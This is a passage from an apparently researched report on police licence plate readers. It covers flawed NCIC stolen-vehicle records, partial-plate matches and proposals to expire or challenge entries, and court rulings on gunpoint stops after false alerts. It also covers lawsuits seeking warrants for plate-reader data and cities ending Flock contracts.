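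Langley's principle that local decisions should stay local is reasonable, since Plymouth might be wrong about an entry. But Flock could tell Minneapolis that Plymouth had suppressed the alert, and why, and let officers there decide for themselves. That would not need the FBI's permission or any change to NCIC.

Langley proposes a way for agencies to challenge entries in the national database. An agency that stopped a car and found nothing wrong would mark the record for deletion. The agency that made the entry would then have a fixed period, perhaps a day or a week, to insist on keeping it. If it did not respond, the record would be deleted.

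Langley's proposal would be less of a change than he suggests. He describes NCIC as a static file with no way to send corrections back, but the FBI already has two similar procedures. When an agency recovers a car that another agency listed as stolen, it places a "locate" message on the record, which normally retires the record ten days after the recovery. An agency that ignores requests for confirmation can also have its record removed. Neither procedure quite fits a case like Feder's, in which police recovered nothing and the entering agency might well have answered. NCIC needs a message that marks a record as wrong and carries a deadline.

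The one-day deadline would not be a heavy burden, because agencies must already answer urgent requests within ten minutes at any hour. A bigger weakness is that a busy clerk could keep every disputed record without looking at it. The FBI could prevent some of this by requiring the agency to recheck the entry against the theft report and record who did so.

### Matches on part of a plate

Even with better records, someone would still have to decide what counts as a match. Investigators want partial matches for witnesses who remember only part of a plate, and they also want some protection against misreads. The Institute for Justice found that officers sometimes enter several versions of one plate, in part to allow for a camera's mistakes. A department looking for a plate that ends in 2 might also enter the version that ends in 7, which may belong to somebody else.

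Each missing digit multiplies the number of possible plates by ten, and each missing letter multiplies it by 26. The entry in Feder's case lacked two digits, so it matched 100 possible plates, only one of which was the plate Jaguar Land Rover had lost. If a witness forgets three letters, there are 17,576 possible plates, though not all of them will be on the road.

A detective searching stored images can check an uncertain match and discard cars of the wrong colour or make before anyone leaves the station. A live alert sends the same uncertain match to a patrol officer, who may take it for a confirmed sighting of a stolen car.

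The witness argument also does not work well for NCIC. The FBI's rules for vehicles require agencies to enter only complete plates in the plate field. If a witness gives part of the plate of a car used in a felony, the agency should put it in a notes field. So when an NCIC entry matches only part of a plate, a likely explanation is that someone made a mistake. There is some case for tolerating partial matches where plates have small or stacked characters that a camera may miss. A department could require a full match for NCIC but still allow partial matches on its own lists, where an officer has deliberately entered a fragment.

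NCIC already gives the kind of warning that might have prevented Feder's stop. If a plate has more than eight characters, NCIC searches only the first eight, and any record it finds this way comes with a warning to verify all the data before taking further action.

The software could also use more of the record. An NCIC entry for a stolen vehicle must include the make and body style and, if there is a plate, the state that issued it. A plate reader that compared these details with its photograph could have detected that the family car in Aurora was not a motorcycle. A mismatch does not prove that the driver is innocent, since thieves put plates from other cars on stolen ones to avoid detection. It would therefore be wrong to discard every such alert, but sensible to hold each one until a dispatcher has looked at the photograph.

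Departments also have some control over which records reach their officers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports in its article *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* that each agency selects the NCIC categories it wants alerts for in Flock's settings. A department that selects a category has also chosen to act on its errors, so it cannot fairly place all the blame on the agency that entered them.

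### Cars that are still stolen

Langley would also like every NCIC entry to expire after a week or a month unless police renew it. But many cars would still be missing when their records lapsed. If police failed to renew a record, the owner would lose the chance of an alert, and an officer who later ran the plate by hand would find nothing and might approach a thief without knowing the car was stolen.

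A 30-day limit would also create a lot of work. An agency now validates a typical stolen-car record once in its first year, but under the limit it would have to renew the record twelve times. A department with 1,000 cars that stayed missing all year would have to do 12,000 checks instead of 1,000. Staff would probably start renewing records in bulk, which would keep incorrect ones active.

Police could avoid most of the harm by letting the alert expire and keeping the record. After 30 days without renewal, a stolen car would remain in NCIC for any officer who ran the plate, but police would no longer send patrol cars after a camera match until someone had called the entering agency. They might lose little by this, since Mourtgos and Adams found that cameras did not increase the share of stolen cars recovered. That result is for stolen cars in general, though, not for old entries.

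Even a seven-day limit would have been too late for Feder, whose record was four days old. It would have spared Esterdahl, unless someone had renewed the entry without reading it. Langley's other proposal would help both kinds of driver more and take less work, since agencies would have to recheck only the entries that another officer had found a reason to doubt. But no one would raise that doubt until a first driver had been stopped, so the proposal cannot replace the second person who is supposed to check the plate when the agency enters it.

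## The view that courts should hold police liable for acting on unchecked alerts

Rules for checking alerts and cancelling bad records have little force if an agency loses nothing by ignoring them, so civil-rights lawyers want courts to impose a penalty. An officer who skips a check saves a minute or two, while the driver suffers nearly all the harm from a mistake. If skipping the check makes the stop unlawful and the driver can collect damages, police departments have a financial reason to require the check. An appeals court's ruling also applies to every department in its territory, including those that would never adopt Roseville's six steps on their own.

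The leading precedent for this view is *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. A week after the ruling, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wrote that the judges had put police on notice that an alert "without human verification, is not enough to pull someone over." The decision is narrower than EFF's description, which matters to anyone who sues.

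### Denise Green's stop

At about 11.15 p.m. on March 30, 2009, Denise Green drove her burgundy Lexus along Mission Street in San Francisco. She was 47, Black, and had no criminal record. A plate reader on a patrol car photographed her plate, 5SOW350, and misread it as 5SOW750, a plate on the hot list.

Officer Alberto Esparza could not read the plate in the blurry photograph, and he had not seen the plate himself. He and his partner had a suspect in custody, so they left the car to other officers. Esparza radioed the alert to dispatch, described a dark Lexus and asked whether 5SOW750 was wanted. Dispatch replied that it was, and that it belonged to a grey GMC truck. As in Plymouth, the query could check only the plate number entered. Esparza did not say whether anyone had compared that number with the plate on the Lexus.

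Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard the exchange and then saw Green drive past. He noticed that the first three characters of her plate matched but did not read the rest. After checking the description with Esparza, he decided on a high-risk stop and followed her while he waited for backup. He stopped behind her at a red light with a clear view of her plate. He later admitted that if he had read all of it, he would have had no reasonable suspicion to stop her.

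Green pulled over at once. At least four officers, and by her count as many as six, pointed guns at her. Kim told her to kneel and handcuffed her, then had to help her up because of her bad knees. By her account, other officers kept their guns on her while she was in handcuffs. Kim ran the full plate number only after officers had searched her and the car and found nothing. According to the ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error*, one officer asked, "It's not a seven?" and another answered, "No, three five zero." Green said the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes, but the city said it was much shorter.

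### What the Ninth Circuit decided

Green sued under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people seek damages from state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. The trial judge ruled against Green without a trial, which a judge may do only if no reasonable jury could find in Green's favor. The three appeal judges therefore had to accept Green's account of any disputed facts. They ruled that a reasonable jury could find that the police had broken the law, but did not decide whether the police had done so.

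The city accepted that an unconfirmed alert did not amount to reasonable suspicion for the stop. San Francisco trained its officers to compare the plate with the alert and to confirm that the number was wanted, but nobody had compared the plate. The city argued that this was Esparza's job and that Kim could assume he had done it, but no written policy gave the job to either man. The judges said Kim could have relied on Esparza if Esparza had looked at the plate and misread it. But Esparza had not said whether he had checked it, and a jury could find it unreasonable to treat his silence as confirmation. Kim also knew that the wanted plate belonged to a grey truck. The city argued that this mismatch made the Lexus more suspicious, since thieves swap plates, but the judges thought it arguably gave Kim reason to check further.

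The judges then considered whether the stop had become an arrest, which would have required probable cause. In *Washington v. Lambert* (1996), the Ninth Circuit had listed circumstances that can justify especially intrusive tactics in an investigative stop:

- the suspect is uncooperative or does something that suggests danger or flight;
- police have information that the suspect is armed;
- the stop closely follows a violent crime;
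- police have information that a crime that may involve violence is about to happen.

None of these applied to Green. The city replied that a stolen car was reason enough, but the judges said reasonable jurors could disagree about that.

The judges also left the excessive force claim to a jury. Officers had other options, such as pointing their guns at the ground. Kim argued that he was not responsible for the guns pointed at Green because he had holstered his own, but the judges observed that the only reason he was not aiming at her was that he was the one restraining her.

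Kim also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The judges held that *Washington* had established the limits on guns and handcuffs long before 2009. Whether Kim could still have believed he was acting lawfully depended on disputed facts, so the judges could not grant him immunity before a trial.

A city is not automatically liable under Section 1983 for what its employees do. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the person suing must show that a city policy or custom, which can include a failure to train officers, caused the violation. The trial judge had dismissed the claim against San Francisco because he saw no violation, and the Ninth Circuit revived it without deciding whether the city's gap in policy caused a violation.

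The judges also refused Green's request to win her constitutional claims without a trial. San Francisco then paid $500,000 to settle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019), so no jury decided the questions the judges had left for it.

EFF is right that the ruling put police on notice, but the statement that an unverified alert cannot justify a stop came from the city's concession, and a police department elsewhere could contest it. *Green* does give later drivers the right to have a jury consider an officer's failure to check the alert.

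### Relayed information and honest mistakes

Four Supreme Court decisions help police who act on information that turns out to be wrong. None involved a plate reader.

In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), an informant told police in St. Bernard, Ohio, that Thomas Hensley had driven the getaway car in an armed robbery, and they sent a "wanted" flyer to other departments. Officers in Covington, Kentucky, remembered the flyer, stopped Hensley's car and found guns. The Supreme Court held that officers may stop someone based on another department's bulletin without knowing the evidence behind it, provided that the issuing department had reasonable suspicion and the stop is not much more intrusive than one that department could have made. If the issuing department lacked reasonable suspicion, the stop is unlawful, although the officers who made it may have a good-faith defence against a lawsuit.

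A hot list is in effect a large collection of such bulletins, so *Hensley* is the natural defence for an officer who acts on an accurate match. It helps less after a misread, because no agency has issued a bulletin for the car the officer stops.

In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), a Phoenix officer stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street. The patrol car's computer showed a warrant for his arrest, which a judge had cancelled 17 days earlier. The officer arrested Evans and found marijuana. Courts sometimes exclude evidence that police obtain unlawfully, to discourage them from doing it again, but the Supreme Court held that excluding this evidence would not discourage mistakes by court clerks. In a separate opinion, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned that police could not reasonably rely on a system that lacked any check on its accuracy and routinely led to false arrests.

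*Herring v. United States* (2009) extended the rule to mistakes in police records. An investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked whether Bennie Dean Herring had any outstanding warrants, and a clerk in neighbouring Dale County said he did. The investigator arrested Herring and found drugs and a pistol. Within about 15 minutes, the clerk discovered the warrant had been withdrawn five months before. The Court voted five to four to let prosecutors use the evidence, because the mistake was isolated, merely negligent and only indirectly connected to the arrest. The majority said the result could be different if police were reckless in keeping their records or if errors were systemic.

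*Heien v. North Carolina* (2014) goes further in one respect than *Evans* and *Herring*, in which the Court decided whether prosecutors could use evidence even if police had violated someone's rights. In *Heien*, a sergeant stopped a car because one of its brake lights was out, although state law required only one working brake light, and a search turned up cocaine. The Court held that the stop had not violated the Constitution because the sergeant's misunderstanding of the law was reasonable. Courts already treated reasonable mistakes of fact the same way, and a misread plate is a mistake of fact.

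Under all four decisions, the litigators can still argue in some cases that police are liable for acting on unchecked alerts. *Heien* protects only reasonable mistakes, and an officer who doesn't read a legible plate while stopped behind it at a red light will have trouble arguing that the mistake was reasonable.

### Excluding evidence and paying damages

Excluding evidence helps only people charged with a crime, and there was no evidence against Green to exclude. For an innocent driver, damages are the only remedy that matters, and the Court in *Herring* did not address whether police must pay them.

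Excluding a gun from evidence may also let a guilty person go free, which is why judges are reluctant to do it for a clerk's error, whereas making a city pay an innocent motorist does not carry that risk. In *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), a case about police who entered a home without waiting long enough at the door, the Supreme Court reasoned against excluding evidence partly because people can sue instead. The litigators can fairly answer that this argument holds only if the lawsuits succeed, and qualified immunity often stops them.

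Many of the recent rulings on plate readers come from criminal cases and contain little about wrongful stops. In *United States v. Porter*, a federal appeals court upheld a stop that followed a plate-reader search, but most of what is new in the ruling concerns warrants. Davis Vanguard's *Judge Denies Motion to Suppress Evidence in Stolen Car Case Involving ALPR* (2025) reports on a San Francisco driver whom police arrested after a Flock alert. The judge admitted the evidence, but the car's owner had reported it stolen a few days earlier in Redding, so the alert appears to have been right.

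*United States v. Terxidor* is closer to the problem. Officers thought a Hyundai's paper plate was fake or stolen because a California plate with a matching number belonged to a Mercedes. The paper plate was a valid temporary one from Georgia. The driver, who was on parole and had a loaded gun in the car, argued on appeal that the officers' mistake was unreasonable. He makes an unappealing test case, but judges who rule against him may also set a standard for drivers who have done nothing wrong.

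### Later rulings on mistaken stops

The clearest victory for a driver since *Green* involved a typing error. In 2013 a New Mexico deputy, about two months out of training, followed the Maresca family's red Ford pickup for no particular reason and typed 525-PLF into her computer instead of 526-PLF. NCIC returned a record for a stolen Chevrolet sedan, with a warning to contact the agency that had entered it. She called for a felony stop without checking the alert. Deputies ordered the parents and their two sons to lie on the highway and handcuffed all four. In *Maresca v. Bernalillo County* (2015), the Tenth Circuit held that this was an arrest without probable cause and that the family had won that claim against the deputy without a trial. The court left the question of excessive force to a jury.

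The Marescas did better than Green because the deputy had made the mistake herself and had nobody else's word to rely on. Her colleague received immunity on the arrest claim because he had relied on her word that the truck was stolen.

In *Sims v. Brown* (2024), the Ninth Circuit divided responsibility in a similar way. One dark morning in 2020, a Seattle lieutenant, Robert Brown, saw Anthony Sims driving with his headlights off. The Chronicle's *Black driver mistakenly detained by Seattle police files lawsuit* says Brown ran the plate on his in-car computer, so this was not a plate-reader alert either. Atlanta Black Star's *Black Delivery Driver Awarded $319K After Seattle Cops Point Guns at Him* (2024) reports that Sims' plate was BEX1947 and the computer returned two near matches, BEX1997 and BEX1974. At least six officers surrounded Sims with guns drawn, frisked him and opened his locked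 trunk.

The judges denied Brown immunity. The officers who came to help him did receive immunity for drawing their guns, because the judges thought it unrealistic to expect each officer to verify the plate. That reasoning did not cover opening the trunk, so the two officers involved could be liable for it. This division is sensible when one person starts a stop and others rush to help. But where a dispatcher or a central camera room handles the alerts, every officer on the street might be relying on somebody else to check, which could leave nobody liable. *Green* partly addresses this problem by requiring some sign that a colleague has checked.

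Four months later, the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024) was more favorable to drivers on police use of guns. In June 2019, a Los Angeles sergeant was looking for a stolen black Suburban limousine when he saw Hasmik Chinaryan driving a very similar one. A check of her plate returned a Dodge Ram, because the state motor vehicle department had issued her husband plates that were one digit off. The sergeant followed her for about ten minutes while she obeyed every traffic law. Then about a dozen officers, with a helicopter overhead, stopped the car. They ordered Chinaryan to lie face down at gunpoint and handcuffed her, her teenage daughter and a friend. They kept all three in handcuffs for about nine minutes after the registration error became apparent.

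The Ninth Circuit held that *Washington* and *Green* had already made clear that reasonable suspicion of car theft did not justify these tactics without facts specific to the case. The officers argued that people in stolen cars are often armed. Kim had argued much the same in *Green*, and the judges again said that a jury should weigh the argument. The lower-risk stop that Los Angeles police already used, in which officers stay behind cover with their guns holstered, would have addressed most of the officers' worries about tinted windows.

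This is hard to reconcile with *Sims*, where the judges found no clearly established law forbidding a high-risk stop on suspicion of theft. They thought Green's treatment had been harsher, since officers had handcuffed her and forced her to her knees. *Chinaryan* carries more weight because it is binding precedent and *Sims* is not. An officer who does no more than briefly point a gun may still be able to argue that no clearly established law forbade it.

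A favourable ruling like *Chinaryan* also doesn't guarantee that officers will be held liable. The judges refused to say that high-risk tactics are always unlawful when police only suspect theft. A jury had already cleared the city and its police department, and one judge thought that verdict made a trial of the individual officers pointless. The majority disagreed and ordered a new trial against the officers, partly because the trial judge had told the jury that they were following a policy of weighing all the circumstances. In December 2024 the court refused to put the case on hold while the officers sought Supreme Court review, according to the California Peace Officers' Association (CPOA, 2025).

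### What departments told their officers

The reaction to *Chinaryan* is the best evidence for the litigators' theory. Two days after the ruling, the LAPD's *High-Risk Stops Based Solely on Belief That Vehicle May Be Stolen* (2024) told all staff not to make high-risk stops on suspicion of vehicle theft alone. The Sacramento Police Department's *High-Risk Vehicle Stops* (2024) followed within six weeks, although nobody had sued Sacramento. The San Francisco Police Department's *Ninth Circuit Opinion on Suspected Stolen Vehicle Stops* told officers not to routinely point guns at people in suspected stolen cars.

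Some of this advice is stricter than the law. *High-Risk Stop Tactics* (2025), a newsletter from the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, tells deputies that pointing a gun at a compliant, unthreatening person is a violation "as a matter of law." In Chinaryan's case, however, the judges left the overall judgment to a jury. Drivers benefit when a department errs on the side of strictness, and the prospect of liability probably explains why this one does.

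But the San Francisco and sheriff's department notices are about guns, handcuffs and ordering people to the ground. Neither includes an instruction to check a plate before a stop. Lawsuits seem to have changed the instructions on the issue officers had just lost in court, which may make a stop based on a false alert less frightening but no less likely. An order also doesn't prove that practice changed. In the 2026 review of Los Angeles, the inspector general still described high-risk stops as a common response to alerts.

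### A different answer in South Carolina

A driver outside the western states may find that no court has ruled on a similar case. In July 2023, deputies in Richland County received a Flock alert for a stolen South Carolina plate, VED953. The photograph was blurred around the edges, but it showed a white Toyota Camry and the plate's characters were legible. A deputy confirmed with NCIC that the South Carolina plate was stolen, then found the Camry. It belonged to Shauna Ashmon and had an Alaska plate with the same number. Deputies handcuffed her and her passenger. A sergeant arrived, asked why Ashmon was in handcuffs if this was not the right plate, and told the deputies they needed to verify plates before a stop.

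The two women spent about five minutes in custody. In *Ashmon v. Zalenski*, a federal magistrate judge in South Carolina recommended in July 2025 that the deputies receive qualified immunity. She wrote that the evidence showed at most "carelessness in misidentifying the Alaska plate" and an error of judgment, which immunity exists to protect. She did not decide whether the stop was lawful.

The recommendation is a weaker precedent for police than it looks, because it was advice to another judge and the women's lawyers had not cited any case with similar facts. *Green*, by then more than eleven years old, came from another region and could not bind the court, but it could have helped to show that the deputies had fair warning. Litigators still face a serious problem. When judges grant immunity without deciding whether police broke the law, the law stays unsettled, and the next officer can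 claim immunity for the same reason.

More rulings will probably follow. The Daily Journal's *Courts deciding limits of license plate reader surveillance in California* describes a growing number of lawsuits, including one by Jason Burkleo, a security worker. Police in Atherton, California, held him face down at gunpoint in 2021 after what his court filings call an erroneous alert.

### One driver, two kinds of error

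The difference between a misread and a record error affects whether the stop itself was lawful, though courts have not announced separate rules for the two. An officer can catch a misread by looking at the car's plate, but that won't reveal an outdated record. In *Chinaryan*, where a state agency had made the mistake, the driver and passengers conceded that police had reasonable suspicion. In *Green*, the parties disputed this because police knew that the reader made mistakes and nobody had looked at the plate.

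Suppose a woman called Ruiz is driving a rented grey Honda through Oakland when an alert reports the car as stolen. An officer follows her for two minutes in daylight. Four officers then order her out at gunpoint, make her kneel and keep her in handcuffs for ten minutes, while she does everything they ask.

In one version, Ruiz's plate ends in 318, the camera reads it as 818, and the officer never compares the plate with the alert. Ruiz has a good chance of persuading a jury that the stop was unlawful from the start, because under *Green* the officer had time to read the plate and no assurance that anyone else had checked it. The backup officers can probably say that they relied on him. Oakland would be liable only if Ruiz could trace the failure to the city's policy, custom or training. If the officers had found drugs in the car, a court might well exclude the drugs from evidence, since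 the officer's own carelessness led directly to the stop and *Herring* mainly protects police from mistakes less directly connected to it.

In the other version, the camera reads the plate correctly but the record is outdated, as in Langley's rental-car example. The rental company has the Honda back, but another city's theft entry is still in NCIC. The officer compares every character, runs the plate again and gets the same result. Ruiz has little chance of winning damages for the stop. If nobody had told the entering agency that the car was back, its suspicion was still reasonable and *Hensley* supports the officer. If the agency knew and forgot to cancel the entry, the stop was arguably unlawful under *Hensley*, but the officer would have a strong claim to immunity. Any drugs found would probably be admissible, because the facts are close to those in *Herring*.

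*Chinaryan* applies to the drawn guns in the same way in both versions. The judges said that officers' confidence in having the right car mattered only to whether they could investigate it, and did not make the people inside more likely to be armed. Ruiz can therefore ask a jury for damages for the gunpoint stop even if every check before it was perfect. By the same reasoning, better cameras and cleaner records would strengthen the case for stopping a car but not for drawing guns. If Ruiz had been driving in South Carolina, she might lose both claims to qualified immunity.

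The agency that left the Honda on the list would be the hardest to hold liable. Courts do not usually treat a clerk's carelessness as a constitutional violation, and Ruiz would need evidence of something like a known pattern of uncorrected records to win under *Monell*. A negligence claim under state law might succeed, subject to any immunity the state gives its agencies. Brian Hofer faced this difficulty after his 2018 stop. According to Midpage's *Hofer v. Emley*, a summary of his case, he alleged that either the San Jose police or the rental company had failed to clear the record, but he did not know which. KTVU's *Sheriff pays East Bay privacy advocate nearly $50K in license plate reader case* reports the same uncertainty, and the sheriff whose deputies had pointed the guns made the payment.

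## The view that plate readers need warrants or should be withdrawn

Damages come only after a stop has gone wrong, and a department that writes its own rules for alerts usually also judges whether its officers followed them. The Institute for Justice, the ACLU and EFF want someone outside the police to have control, and argue that officers should need a judge's warrant to search plate-reader records. Some campaigners want cities to take the cameras down. Both demands come mainly from concern about tracking ordinary drivers, so they only partly address false alerts.

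### Police auditing police

Flock logs every search along with the reason the officer typed, so a supervisor can in principle spot misuse. The groups' main example of this check failing is Norfolk, Virginia. According to EFF and ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in an appeal over the city's cameras, Norfolk police first downloaded their logs in February 2025, years into their Flock contract, and nobody reviewed them until May. By then users had run more than 230,000 searches. Nobody checked that the case numbers were real, because the department considered that too time-consuming. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) adds that one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" as the reason, and that three entries, "cj," "stolen" and "inv," accounted for nearly a third of the searches.

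State law has not fixed this. Since July 2025, Virginia has required internal audits and annual reports and has banned agencies from sharing plate data outside the state. A state commission then found 20 agencies giving continuous access to out-of-state police and nine giving it to federal agencies. Almost a third of Virginia's agencies did not answer the commission's survey, so the true numbers may be higher.

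The Institute's database lists 279 incidents. Most of the recent ones concern alleged misuse by police employees, including searches for partners, former partners or acquaintances. Internal audits caught some of these cases, including one involving a deputy in Habersham County, Georgia, but some departments leave the checking to journalists. In Pinellas County, Florida, reporters noticed unusual patterns in the logs, and police then arrested a deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

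The same weakness affects what the public knows about false alerts. Roseville counted its own misreads and reported that none had led to a stop, while in Los Angeles an inspector general who reports to a civilian commission reported 161 false alerts. This difference is a good reason to have outsiders examine alerts, but a weaker reason to require a warrant, which serves a different purpose.

### Why the groups want a warrant

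The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant for a search that invades someone's reasonable expectation of privacy. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause. *United States v. Knotts* (1983) is an obstacle for the groups because the Supreme Court said there that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements from one place to another. Even the people suing Norfolk accept that a single photograph of a plate is not a search.

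Their argument is about the accumulation of photographs. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, because the records revealed the whole of his movements. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland, applied the same reasoning to Baltimore, where planes had photographed about 90% of the city for about twelve hours a day. Police kept the images for 45 days and could use them to retrace anyone's movements.

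The groups say a plate-reader database gives police much the same power. Without leaving the station, an officer can find out where a driver went two weeks ago, before anyone suspected the driver of anything.

### The Norfolk ruling

Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, represented by the Institute for Justice, sued Norfolk in 2024 over its 176 Flock cameras. On January 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city without a trial. Judge Mark Davis held that the two drivers could challenge the photographing of their cars and the storage of the images, but not searches of the database, because police had never looked up their plates outside the lawsuit.

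Davis still considered what a search could have revealed. The cameras stood in 75 clusters in a city of 66 square miles. In four and a half months, they had photographed one driver's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times, and recorded each car's full plate two or three times a day on average. When a car appeared more than once in a day, the sightings were typically miles apart, with 45 to 50 minutes between them. By comparison, the phone records in *Carpenter* averaged 101 locations a day. Davis concluded that Norfolk's cameras did not capture all of anyone's movements. He accepted that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but found that Norfolk's had not yet done so.

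This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it gives other cities little guidance because Davis declined to say how many sightings would be too many. He acknowledged that a camera on every corner might change the answer. EFF and the ACLU reply that Norfolk's cameras already belong to a far larger network, and they quote the city's police chief as saying it would be difficult to drive any distance without encountering a camera.

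The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, filed in April, also urges the judges to treat the camera programme as a search. The case still appeared to be undecided in late November, when a Crow's Nest news digest, *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026), summarised a report on the appeal. The digest said officers had given reasons such as a stolen pet and "protestor identification" for searching the system.

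The Supreme Court has since helped the drivers somewhat by holding, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), that police conduct a search when they obtain location records from Google. But a phone keeps recording as its owner moves around, so *Chatrie* does not answer Davis's main point, that fixed cameras record a car only now and then.

### San Jose and a split among judges

San Jose, California, faces two lawsuits over its nearly 500 plate-reading cameras. EFF and the ACLU of Northern California brought one in state court for two non-profit groups, relying on the state constitution. Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj dismissed it on October 2, 2026. *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (Menconi, 2026) reports that the judge followed an earlier state appeals ruling that drivers on public streets have no reasonable expectation of privacy. *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance,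 EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* (Nishar and Crocker, 2026) objects that he overlooked the Supreme Court's decisions on location data collected over time. The groups are appealing, according to *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (Cedar News, 2026).

The Institute for Justice brought the other suit in federal court for three residents, and the case was still pending in October. San Jose keeps its camera data for 30 days, and users searched it nearly 2.5 million times in the second half of 2025. The residents want the city to delete the data within 24 hours unless police have a warrant or a recognised exception applies. They also want the court to declare the city's operation of the cameras unlawful and award them one dollar.

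The day before the state suit failed, a federal judge in Oklahoma gave the groups their clearest victory so far. Reason's *Despite a Notable Victory in Oklahoma* (2026) reports that a Tulsa County deputy looked up a car's past movements when his only ground for suspicion was its California plate. He typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, though he had seen no violation. Judge Sara Hill held in *United States v. Kyle* that the lookup was a search that required a warrant.

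Less than two months later, a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, found her reasoning unpersuasive. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, quotes his view that the cameras provide only "a snapshot" of a car's location. The deputy's search in Oklahoma had returned more than 50 sightings over a month, or about two a day, which is no more than the cameras recorded in Norfolk. The judges therefore disagree about both the law and how much the cameras record. Most courts have sided with the police, so for now a city that wants to require warrants for these searches would have to adopt that rule itself.

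### The wrongful stops a warrant could prevent

Requiring a warrant for stored data would not stop a false alert about a stolen car, because an alert does not depend on anyone searching a driver's past movements. Davis noted that hot lists work differently and had "limited relevance" to his case. Even the 24-hour limit proposed for San Jose would leave plenty of time for an alert. The declaration the residents want could have a larger effect if it forced the city to switch off its cameras.

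Even requiring a warrant for every hot-list entry would not help much. A judge would ask whether police had good reason to look for a particular car, and the owner's theft report would normally be enough. In Denise Green's case, a judge would presumably have approved the entry for the wanted truck, and the reader would still have misread the plate on her Lexus. A warrant for a stolen rental car would have been justified on the day of the theft but would have protected no one after the customer returned the car.

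Gowri Nayar, a legal intern at EFF, described six wrongful detentions linked to plate readers. Five began with live alerts, including the detentions of Green, the family in Aurora and Jason Burkleo, whose plate the reader misread by one letter. The sixth was Isoke Robinson's, in Detroit. After a shooting by someone in a Dodge Charger, police used plate-reader data to list the Chargers in the area. A camera had recorded Robinson's two miles away. Officers handcuffed her, put her two-year-old son in a patrol car and impounded her Charger for three weeks. Nobody checked whether her car had a missing fog light, as the car used in the shooting did.

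A warrant requirement might have spared Robinson if a judge had refused to let police collect the plates of every Charger nearby. But a judge could also have approved the search, since police were investigating a shooting and knew the type of car. The judge would have ruled before the search, but the officers made their worst mistake after it, when they treated a name on a list as a suspect. The same may be true of a case in Lexington, Kentucky, in September 2026. According to the Institute for Justice, officers went to an innocent couple's home at night with guns drawn because a Flock camera had wrongly linked their truck to a road rage case.

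Warrants would do more to prevent stops based on a hunch. The Institute says police have used plate readers to pull people over merely because their routes seemed suspicious. An officer with no better reason would have little evidence to give a judge.

Taking the cameras down would end their false alerts, but it would not end gunpoint stops over suspected car theft. The stops in *Maresca*, *Sims* and *Chinaryan* all began with an officer checking a plate without a plate reader. A city would also lose whatever reduction in car theft the cameras had produced.

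### Cities that ended their contracts

By November 2026 more than 100 local governments had paused or ended contracts with Flock, according to a count by the mapping project DeFlock that Crow's Nest cites. Oak Park, Illinois, withdrew in 2025. Several places acted because of how people used or shared the data. Lufkin, Texas, disabled its cameras after an officer allegedly made more than 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and her acquaintances. Pflugerville, also in Texas, covered its cameras when a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access.

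The Los Angeles Police Department's chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, told a local television station that the department would stop using Flock until a contract settled its "data, privacy, security and sharing concerns," Straight Arrow reported. The decision is often attributed to false alerts instead, because the Flock agreement lapsed on July 10, 2026, the day the inspector general's critical review came out. The department's concerns were months old. In March, a police commissioner had asked how the department could be sure that federal immigration agents were not getting its data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD's relationship with Flock Safety under scrutiny from oversight body*. The police chief had already ordered an internal audit after reports that a Flock configuration error had exposed data from nearby Ventura County.

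Four days after the break, the Police Commission heard that the department was negotiating a new contract, according to Los Angeles City Council District 13's *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?* (2026). The commission voted that any new plate-reader contract, with Flock or another company, must first go through public comment and a separate vote. As of late July, Los Angeles had let its agreement lapse but had not decided to give up plate readers or Flock.

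The lapse may not have ended alerts in the city either. Flock had hundreds of cameras there, according to the council district's post, while Straight Arrow reports nearly 2,000 in the police department's network. If both figures are right, most of the cameras belonged to other systems. A city that changes vendors may get better control of its data, but its officers will still receive false alerts if the new cameras check plates against the same faulty records.

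### Flock's proposals

In August 2026 Flock suggested that police departments keep plate data for only seven days and audit their own searches, but left the retention period up to each department. The Institute for Justice (2026) called this "window dressing." Its lawyer Robert Frommer said the people responsible for audits in Norfolk were understaffed, and concluded that "the police cannot police themselves." His colleague Michael Soyfer complained that the word "warrant" did not appear in the proposals.

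The Institute is right that a voluntary limit protects nobody in a city that ignores it. Still, keeping records for seven days instead of 30 would be an improvement. The Tulsa County deputy would have seen a week of the driver's movements instead of a month. Shorter retention could also make the Institute's lawsuits harder to win, since its constitutional argument depends on how much the records reveal about a person's life.

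Neither proposal would do much about false alerts. A camera can flag a returned rental car even if it deletes the image an hour later, and an audit of officers' searches would not examine automatic alerts. The Institute's criticism also applies to its own remedy, because requiring a warrant to search stored data would not cover these alerts either.

### Live alerts only for the gravest cases

A city could instead keep its cameras but limit live alerts to emergencies, such as abductions, and to suspects wanted for serious violence. Detectives could still search stored images for stolen cars, with a warrant if the law or the city required one. They would then have time to check a match before anyone approached the driver. Virginia already limits hot-list alerts to certain categories. Such limits would prevent most of the stops described so far only if they excluded alerts for ordinary car theft.

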